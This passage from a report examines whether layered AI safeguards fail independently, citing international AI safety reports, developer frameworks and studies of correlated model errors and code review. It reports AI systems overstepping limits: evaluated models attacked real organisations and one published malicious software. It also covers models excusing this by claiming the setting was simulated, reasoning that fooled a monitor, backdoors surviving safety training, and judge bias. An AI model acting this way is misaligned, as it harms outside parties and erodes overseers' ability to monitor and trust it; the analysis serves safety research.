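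Ee and colleagues also described an accident in January 1961, when an American B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process. It had four safety mechanisms, but the fall disengaged one and the aircraft's breakup defeated two more, leaving a single low-voltage switch to prevent an explosion. They used the accident to show the danger of relying on one layer or a handful. It also shows the danger of dependence between layers, because one accident defeated three of them.

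Ee and colleagues did not think AI developers could simply copy the nuclear industry. Engineers can estimate how often a pump breaks, but estimating how often an AI safeguard will fail is much harder. Reactors also follow a few well-known designs, and operators can shut them down, a point Ee and colleagues took from Leveson. They preferred cybersecurity as a model because, like AI, it has fast-changing systems and determined attackers. Such attackers are also a problem for the Swiss cheese model, because in Reason's account the holes line up for a moment, whereas an attacker keeps searching for a way through.

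Under the proposal, a developer could look for gaps in its protection by going through the functions an organization must perform, the stages of a model's development, or the known methods of attack. For the most important functions, Ee and colleagues wanted "multiple independent measures," but a list of measures cannot show whether they are independent. A content filter and a human reviewer would count as two measures even if the reviewer had stopped reading whatever the filter let through.

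### Three editions of an international report

The idea reached governments through a series of scientific reports that followed the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. In a paragraph on the Swiss cheese model, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggests that "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" may be advisable, so that if one fails, the others will still be effective. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the full edition published in January, repeats this wording and adds a comparison with infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and handwashing are all imperfect, but together they can greatly reduce infections.

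Both editions recommend independent layers without explaining how to achieve or check independence. They also overstate what independence can provide, since even an independent layer will miss some of the hazards that get past the others. Neither edition claims in these passages that existing AI safeguards are independent.

As with hospital double checks, safeguards that operate separately may still fail together. For instance, two filters might miss the same requests because both learned from similar examples. The January 2025 edition mentions controls on the laboratory equipment and chemicals an attacker would need, which are a more promising kind of layer. A supplier who screens customers can stop a dangerous order whatever a chatbot has told the buyer. But even these layers could still be coupled, since a developer might accept weaker safeguards on its model because it expects suppliers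 to catch dangerous orders, much as BP's engineers relied on a later test at Macondo.

In November 2025, the project published an update on technical safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, drew four slices of cheese for AI:

- training that limits harmful behavior
- safeguards in the finished product, such as filters on what users can obtain
- monitoring after release
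- society's ability to resist and recover from harm

The discussion of these layers says only that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed, and it does not mention independence. The caption goes further, saying that layering flawed techniques can offer "much stronger protection," which is true only if the techniques do not usually fail together.

The next full edition restored the word "independent" and made it part of the definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explained that defense in depth means "creating layers of independent safeguards," whereas independence had previously been something that "may be advisable." On a strict reading, safeguards that all fail for the same reason are not defense in depth. But a hurried reader could assume that any safeguards described as defense in depth are independent.

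The 2026 edition also describes ways safeguards can weaken one another. People who oversee AI systems tend to trust them too much. Developers can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but if they also train the model to make this text look harmless, it can learn to mislead the monitor. Bengio and colleagues list these problems as limitations of particular safeguards and do not connect them to the independence in their definition. The chain-of-thought problem is an example of behavioral coupling, because the training layer changes the model in a way that undermines the monitoring layer.

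### What developers say about their layers

OpenAI names defense in depth as one of its five core safety principles. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, which was online by July 2025, lists four layers of training, which teach models to hold safety values, follow instructions even when they conflict, be reliable under uncertainty and resist hostile inputs. The other layers are monitoring after release, intelligence from public sources and information security.

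OpenAI writes that all of these defenses "would need to fail" for an incident to occur. This is true even if their failures are closely linked, and the company does not claim that they are independent. The four training layers all shape the same model, so they are the most likely to share a weakness. OpenAI also says it tests its safeguards both individually and end to end, though only the end-to-end tests could reveal coupling.

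*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes the layers OpenAI added after a model got around some of its restrictions during limited internal use. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused access to it, then rebuilt its safety system around defense in depth and close monitoring. The company wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model further, added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task, and gave users better ways to inspect and control the work.

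OpenAI tested the new monitoring system by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. This test is better evidence than adding up the results of separate tests, because it shows what got past the safeguards in realistic conditions. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards after seeing failures like these, so the test shows little about how they would handle new kinds of failure.

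The rebuilt system also gives users a reason to rely on the monitor. When the monitor pauses a session, the user examines the work and decides whether to continue. Users who expect the monitor to catch problems may pay less attention to sessions it has not paused, and those who have seen many false alarms may quickly approve the next paused session. OpenAI did not report how carefully users checked, though it said it was tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

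OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for the most serious risks, sets out the safeguards the company expects to need and how it will confirm that they are sufficient. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said it would describe these safeguards in Safeguards Reports, in line with its principle of defense in depth. An internal group reviews the reports and assesses the remaining risk. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to these risks. By August, it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

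In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's framework treats ordinary layers of mitigation as enough for "High" threats and probably for "Critical" ones. A model reaches the Critical level if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. The more severe the harm, the lower the acceptable chance of every layer failing, and very low estimates of that chance depend heavily on the assumption that the layers fail independently.

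Anthropic's documents also focus on whether the safeguards as a whole are good enough. Anthropic described, in non-binding plans, a defense-in-depth strategy with four main layers to keep people from using its models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) then argued that its safeguards met the company's own standard for models that could help develop such weapons. A set of safeguards could meet that standard even if some were dependent, as long as the developer had allowed for this.

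GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic substantially revised the policy behind that standard in February 2026, and that earlier versions tied a model's capabilities to required safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 8 provides for risk reports and external review. Outside reviewers could use that process to ask which safeguards might fail for the same reason.

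Google DeepMind uses the same language. Dung and Mai (2025) report in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety presents a range of techniques and appeals to defense in depth when discussing misuse.

### Techniques that fail under the same conditions

Dung and Mai, of Ruhr University Bochum and the University of Bonn, examined how correlated failures affect layered defense, a question most of these documents leave open. They compare a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten failed independently, all of them would fail together only once in ten billion times. If they always failed together, the overall failure rate would be 10%, ten times that of the single technique.

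Even a small shared weakness would make the system fail far more often. Suppose some condition defeats all ten techniques at once one time in 1,000, and their failures are otherwise independent. The system then fails about one time in 1,000, which is ten million times as often as the original calculation predicts. Adding more techniques with the same weakness would do almost nothing to lower that rate.

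Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques for alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI gives the ratings, guided by written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalization, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
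- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the result.

They judged whether each technique might fail under seven conditions, which they call failure modes. "Yes" in the table means the technique is vulnerable.

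| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
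| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behavior in training carries over in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The three cheapest techniques, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, have nearly the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai concluded that relying on them alone carries high risk. They also concluded that companies should develop potentially catastrophic AI more cautiously if the failures of all their techniques are highly correlated. They argued that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures are less correlated with those of existing ones.

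A simple example supports that advice. Suppose an existing layer misses 10% of hazards, and there are two candidates for a second layer. The first candidate misses 5% of all hazards but 40% of those the existing layer misses, so the pair would miss 4% of all hazards. The second candidate misses 20% of all hazards, independently of the existing layer, so the pair would miss 2%. The second candidate is the better addition, even though it misses four times as many hazards when tested alone.

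Dung and Mai singled out debate and representation engineering as a promising pair, because for almost every condition at least one of them is not vulnerable. The exception is when behavior that was good in training generalizes dangerously, a condition to which every technique except Scientist AI is vulnerable. They also thought Scientist AI and iterated amplification had the fewest weaknesses. Both would be expensive, so publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue them than companies racing each other.

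The table lists iterated amplification as safe from faked good behavior and from collusion, but according to the accompanying discussion, it may be prone to both. It would then have four weaknesses, compared with two for representation engineering. Combining techniques may also be difficult. RLHF and RLAIF fit easily into current training methods, but Scientist AI would need new ones, and nobody knows whether debate works in practice. The techniques that differ most from current ones may therefore be the hardest to add to existing models.

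A reader cannot calculate a failure rate from the table either. Dung and Mai defined a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques can share one without always failing together. Suppose two techniques fail only under a shared condition that occurs 10% of the time, and each then fails half the time, independently of the other. Each fails 5% of the time overall, and both fail together 2.5% of the time. That is ten times the product of their failure rates, but half the rate of either technique alone. Dung and Mai called their analysis exploratory, and putting numbers on it would require measuring how often models make the same mistakes.

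Dung and Mai's analysis also covers only techniques that make a model safer through training or design. It leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they thought were promising additional layers because they work so differently. The heavy overlap in the table is therefore a reason to doubt stacks made mostly of similar training methods, such as the four training layers on OpenAI's list, but it is weaker evidence against combining training with a monitor.

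Dung and Mai's analysis mostly leaves out behavioral coupling. They asked whether two techniques would fail under the same conditions, not whether adding one would make the other worse. They come closest when they warn that combining representation engineering with training may teach a model to deceive more effectively. Such a model could also defeat other safeguards that had worked before, but they list the problem in their table only as a weakness of representation engineering. The analysis also leaves out people who relax because they trust another layer, such as a developer who tests a model less because it will be monitored.

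### Why imperfect layers are still worth having

Dung and Mai nevertheless supported defense in depth, because preventing a potential catastrophe requires more reliability than any single technique seems able to provide. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it misbehave only when its instructions contained a certain trigger. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor, even when the researchers combined several methods. The result shows why one kind of protection is not enough and why stacking similar kinds may not help.

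The November 2025 update to the international report says that sophisticated attackers given ten tries could get a model to ignore its safeguards about half the time. If every try had the same chance of success, that chance was about 6.7%. A second, independent safeguard that also missed 6.7% of attacks would cut the attackers' success over ten tries from 50% to about 4%. If the second safeguard instead missed half of the attacks that got past the first, the attackers would succeed about 29% of the time. Real attackers learn from each failure, so their chances would probably rise with each try, but even a strongly dependent second layer could be worth having. As with the medication checkers, though, developers could lose the benefit if they relaxed the first safeguard because they had added the second.

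Some recent work on layers is more careful about independence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." It states explicitly that miss rates multiply, and treats this as a claim to correct wherever the layers are not independent. *Towards Safe World Models* (October 2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, calls for safeguards with "partially independent" observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or faulty component cannot defeat them all.

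The survey also recommends deliberately making safeguards depend on each other in some ways. One safeguard's uncertainty should change what the system plans to do, and an alarm should give another safeguard the authority to intervene in time. The conflicting instructions at Überlingen showed that designers also have to decide in advance which safeguard takes priority.

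## Evidence on whether AI safeguards weaken one another or fail together

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organizations. Several safeguards had failed or were missing at the same time. Anthropic later reran parts of the incidents with small changes to see which changes affected the models' behavior. Investigators could never do this with the people at Überlingen or Macondo.

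Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, described three incidents in which models attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic added a fourth in a fuller assessment that September. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

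The isolated test environment was the outermost layer, and the model's own restraint, which comes from training, was behind it. The models ran without another layer, the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. Anthropic leaves these filters out of such tests because they would flag too much of the exercise.

Leaving out the filters is easier to justify when a test is isolated, so people may have removed one layer while relying on another, as Uber did before the Tempe collision. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute also ran Mythos 5 without the filters in a test that deliberately included internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there too.

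### Whether belief in the isolation loosened the models' restraint

In these incidents, the models may have held back less because they took the isolation for granted. An attack on a simulated company hurts nobody. If a model attacks because it thinks the company is simulated, its trust in the isolation has weakened its own restraint, much as the tank operator's trust in a cut-off weakened his attention. Anthropic does not describe the incidents as coupling between layers, but it gave a similar explanation in July, saying that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation.

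In September, Anthropic said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what it wrote. Anthropic now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Its researchers tested what influenced the models by restarting them at key points in the incidents, sometimes after changing what the models had just read or written.

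| Model | Change | Reruns in which the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | A fictional name replaced the real company's name | 100% |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning began by stating that the setting was simulated | 100% |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning began by stating that the setting was real | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
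| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction prohibiting access | 0% |

The internal research model fits the interpretation best. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and had wrongly decided that it was a replica. In the original incident, it stopped attacking when it recognized a real company. Telling it whether the setting was real was enough to make it stop every time or never, so its restraint depended on whether it believed the setting was real.

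Mythos 5 fits less well. With the added signs, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it carried on just as often, so doubts about the isolation were not enough to restore its restraint. Only the flat statement stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to continue in 22% of reruns.

The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation may also have been a result of its decision to attack rather than a cause. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated such evidence as a sign of the real internet after only 1% of its actions. The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged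 this in up to 88% of answers soon after it committed to its plan, but in only about 15% later. This suggests that the model became more certain that it was in a simulation as it went on, perhaps because that belief let it finish the task.

Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company from the test network and the name nearly matched the fictional target's. The model was still relying on an outer layer, because it used the network's boundary to judge what it was allowed to attack, whether or not it thought the isolation prevented harm. A notice about permission therefore had far more effect than proof that the company was real.

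In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 never described the setting as simulated. It tried to quit the task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running. It then attacked outside systems that it took to be part of the exercise. The incident combined two failures, since the model could not exit the task and the test environment did not keep it away from outside systems. The model's own restraint was partly intact.

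Anthropic also built simulated versions of the tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about a third. In every harmful run, the model had said that the setting was fake, or at least that the people in it were. This is consistent with the coupling interpretation, but the models were right about these settings, and nobody knows how often they would have taken such actions in a real one.

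Another possible explanation is training. Anthropic thinks that because many of its training environments are simulations, models may tend to conclude they are in one whenever they are uncertain. Such a model would be more like the Chernobyl staff, who in Reason's account had never learned to be afraid, than like an operator who relaxes because of a particular safeguard. Better isolation would have prevented these incidents without changing this habit.

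### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

After the incidents, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught them. One monitor, which reviews a model's work after the event, including its written reasoning, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and showed it the rest of the record. The model's claims that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too.

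This is clearer evidence that one AI safeguard can weaken another than any of the findings about the models' beliefs, because the researchers changed a single input and measured the result. The biased reasoning that accompanied the failure of restraint also disabled the check behind it. The monitor depended on the internal research model's reasoning in a different way. It would have flagged that incident, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. A monitor like this may work best while a model is still partly restrained, and so be less reliable when restraint has failed and developers need it most.

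Another monitor, which Anthropic uses in its coding product, judges each action before it happens. It had different weaknesses:

| Incident | Share of actions the coding product's monitor would have blocked | Review after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Would probably have missed it |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Would have flagged it |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have flagged it |

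At least one of the two safeguards would probably have caught each incident, so they complement each other here, but three incidents are far too few to estimate how often both would miss the same one. The coding product's monitor may have blocked so little in the last case because it was instructed to allow intended exercises of this kind. The cyberattack filters that Anthropic had left out would have blocked all three incidents. Newly built live monitors also caught the behavior reliably, but Anthropic already knew what kind of failure they had to catch.

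A developer can also create a dependence between a model and its monitor by training the model against the monitor. The 2026 international report warned that this can make the monitor less informative.

### People who review code that AI has written or checked

Software companies provide much more evidence about how people respond to AI. A colleague usually reviews a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, before it goes into a product. AI now writes many pull requests and often reviews them too.

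He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Output did roughly double. By the end, the company was labeling about 90% of its changes as AI-written, and its review process looked very different:

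| Share of changes with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Nearly all of the decline was in reviews with comments, which are most likely to reflect careful reading. Some of the decline probably reflects behavioral coupling. Late in the period, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, so managers were replacing human checks because an automated one existed.

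Workload explains much of the rest. The number of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. A typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. If reviewers had relaxed because a bot was also checking, the number of changes they commented on would probably have fallen. It held steady, which suggests that they were doing as much careful work as before and had no time for more. He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, because AI review arrived for everyone at about the same time.

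The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow an AI-written change. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues warned that neither measure captures hidden defects, serious incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

Stable results also don't show that human review stayed as strong. Suppose that a reviewer who writes comments catches 60% of the bugs in a change, and that silent approval catches none. The fall from 39% to 21% would then let more bugs past human review. An AI reviewer could make up the difference by catching only about 18% of the bugs in the changes it reviewed, provided its misses were independent of the humans'. Total protection would then be unchanged, even though human review had weakened.

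Studies of public GitHub projects differ on how often AI-generated changes are reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI, and that the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, the review rate fell below 30%. A few very active accounts may therefore explain much of the apparent lack of review for AI code.

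Other evidence suggests that people look harder at AI code. In the company that He and colleagues studied, an AI-written change was no less likely to get a human review than another change of similar size by the same author in the same month, and it drew about 9% more human comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, most of whom said they trusted AI-written changes less at first, although they reported checking them in largely the same ways. These findings fit the experiments on shared checking, in which people kept up their effort when a partner had proved unreliable. If distrust explains the extra scrutiny, reviewers may become less careful as AI code improves.

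### Reviewing after an AI has reviewed

A reviewer who distrusts an AI author may still trust an AI checker. In a survey described in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one developer worried that reviewers would ignore other problems, assuming the bot would have mentioned them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) goes further, using practitioners' comments to build a theory that automated review makes human review shallower and that reviewers who read less closely develop less skill. That would resemble the suggested effect of the conflict alert on the controllers at Überlingen. Both accounts rest on practitioners' opinions rather than measurements.

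*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarizes more direct evidence from a controlled study. Expert developers who saw an AI-generated review found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones. They also saved no time and felt no more confident. The AI review had changed where they looked. This extra layer seems not to have helped them find serious problems, but it did not make them worse at finding them either, so the study does not show net harm.

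*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites two other controlled findings. In one, people who wrote code with an AI assistant produced less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. In the other, people relied less on a machine's answer if they had to form their own judgment before seeing it. This remedy resembles hiding one inspector's marks from the next, and it would help with AI reviewers only if the human actually examined the work before seeing the AI's review.

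### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Safeguards can also fail together even when none of them responds to another. Engineers faced this problem long before AI wrote code, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system runs every version and uses the majority's output. A majority vote fails when most versions are wrong, while a stack of checks fails only when every check does, but both depend on failures being independent.

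In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities work from the same specification, without communicating, to write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. The versions failed on the same tests significantly more often than independence would predict. The programmers weren't relying on one another, so the result shows that programs can fail together without any behavioral coupling.

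Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They paired various coding agents and models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 setups produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, at least two programs failed together on 429 tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115.

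Writing programs in different languages did not stop them from failing together. Ron and colleagues examined 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, and 81 of those pairs had failed on exactly the same tests. Two independent programs that each failed 419 tests in a million would be expected to fail together on fewer than one. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. They were supposed to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses the points. They instead used the circle passing through all three points, which can be much larger.

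Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Part of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which had failed 10,469 tests by itself. No group of three failed more than 419. Groups that failed any tests failed about 416 on average, so nearly all of the remaining failures probably came from the same set of tests. Voting removed errors that only one program in a group made, but not errors that several shared.

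*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used more varied material, with 224 programming problems, 12 models, five languages and three prompt styles. Voting among five programs raised the average share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, which would have brought the share to roughly 95%. Groups of three achieved 43% of the possible improvement. When all the programs came from one model, the proportion fell below 30%.

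The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt. A company that has a model check its own program under a different prompt would therefore benefit less than if it used a different model as the checker. The overall result is close to that of two human checking experiments, in which pairs achieved about half of the improvement expected from independent checkers. However, the tasks were too different for this similarity to mean much.

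### Models that choose the same wrong answers

Two studies from 2025 compared much larger numbers of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions to check whether models picked the same wrong answer. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, mostly answering questions with ten choices, the figures were 42% and 13%.

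Models from the same company tended to agree more, but models from different companies could also make nearly identical errors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs.

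These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not conditional miss rates. They matter most when one model checks another's answers against its own. Suppose the checker also gets wrong 30% of the questions the first model got wrong. If it chose at random among three wrong answers, it would match, and so approve, 10% of the first model's mistakes. If the two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, it would approve 18%. In tests of this kind of checking, Kim and colleagues found that models overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company or family.

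Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce:

**similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A score of 0 means two models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every answer, but the calculation is simple for yes-or-no questions. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions, since both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they instead agree on 91%, the score is (91 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of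 questions, so each makes 55% of the other's mistakes. THERP, the method from the nuclear industry, gives the same conditional miss rate for its "high" level of dependence.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Meta model 67%, but when tested against the right answers, they scored 41% and 51%.

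Two newer models can make a safer pair than two older ones even if the newer models' errors are more similar. If two older models each miss 10% of hazards, and each also misses 30% of the hazards the other misses, the pair misses 3%. If two newer models each miss only 2%, but each also misses 60% of the hazards the other misses, the pair misses 1.2%. In the newer pair, however, the second model catches only 40% of the hazards the first misses, compared with 70% in the older pair. A developer who assumed independence would expect the newer pair to miss 0.04% of hazards, one-thirtieth of the actual rate.

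Both studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from watching an agent work for hours. Goel and colleagues also could not show that similarity caused the judges' bias, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared reviews of scientific papers, suggests that similar overlap exists in open-ended work. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Agreement is not always bad, since two reviewers may both notice a real flaw. But adding an AI to a human reviewer brought almost as many new points as adding a second human would have, while adding an AI to another AI brought fewer.

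### Measuring a builder and its checker together

Ghanem argues that independence belongs to a pair, not to either member. A checker may be nearly independent of one model and share many blind spots with another. His analysis starts from two quantities that vary with the situation: the chance that the builder introduces a flaw, and the chance that the checker misses a flaw that is there. If the two work separately, then:

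**flaws that get through = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance**

The covariance is positive when the builder tends to introduce flaws in the same situations where the checker tends to miss them. The simple multiplication leaves this term out. To estimate its effect, Ghanem proposes comparing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws with its miss rate on flaws that someone else has planted. If it misses 20% of the builder's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, so twice as many flaws get through as independence would predict. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the checker is especially good at catching this builder's flaws.

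Ghanem's larger concern is that one family of models may write software, defend it and test it for weaknesses, with the same blind spots at every stage. Experiments have measured parts of this problem, such as similarity between programs and bias in judges, but he acknowledges that nobody has directly measured failures across all three stages. He also notes that some tools, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, do not learn from the same data as the models. These tools can provide more independence for the properties they cover, but they cannot check whether the specification is right. That limit would matter for the ambiguous parts of the missile specification.

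The ratio detects shared error, but it could fail to detect behavioral coupling. Suppose a human reviewer misses 10% of planted flaws and 20% of a model's own flaws. The company then adds a second AI check, and the reviewer relaxes and misses 20% and 40%. The ratio is still 2, even though the reviewer now misses twice as many flaws.

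## What a safety case for AI should show about its layers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer who describes several layers in a safety case usually wants credit for all of them, since layers that each miss a few hazards should together miss very few. Engineers in older industries give that credit only after checking whether the layers can fail together. Their checks mostly cover shared equipment and shared causes, so an AI developer who used them would also need to test for behavioral coupling.

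### How a safeguard earns credit at a chemical plant

Chemical engineers often estimate accident risk with layer of protection analysis, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set out in a 2001 guidebook. The analyst multiplies how often something goes wrong by the miss rate of each safeguard that could stop the accident. If a valve sticks open once in ten years and two safeguards miss 10% and 1% of such events, the accident should happen about once in 10,000 years.

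The analyst may include a safeguard in this sum only if it qualifies as an independent protection layer. It must be able to prevent this particular accident by itself in the time available, and it must not depend on the accident's initial cause or on any other safeguard in the sum. Plant staff must be able to confirm its miss rate through inspections, tests and records. By convention, the safeguard must stop at least nine in ten of the events that reach it.

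These rules exclude many safeguards that look separate in a diagram. An alarm and an automatic shutdown that read the same level sensor cannot both count as layers, because one stuck sensor disables both. Two alarms that call the same operator normally count as one layer, since both fail if the operator is away or misjudges the situation.

The rules do not cover what people believe about the other layers. The automatic cut-off that Busby and Hughes described, which led a tank operator to walk away, could have had its own sensor and valve and met every condition. But the calculation starts with how often operators forget to stop filling a tank. If that figure came from operators who had no cut-off, it was out of date as soon as the plant installed one. Later guidance from the Center requires plants to review the effects of changes, and that review would be a natural time to measure again how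 often operators forget.

The requirement for inspections and records would help AI developers even if their safety layers weren't coupled. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors may be less likely than the public to seek such help, but a filter that isn't running misses every dangerous request. If a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests where it runs, and 5% of all dangerous requests go through channels where it doesn't run, it misses about 6% overall.

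IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, applies a comparable rule to people. It calls reviewers "independent" only if they are technically, managerially and financially separate from the developers. Ghanem points out that two companies can meet all three conditions while using the same AI model, or models that learned from the same public code. Their software could then have the same blind spots.

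### When layers have a fraction of their failures in common

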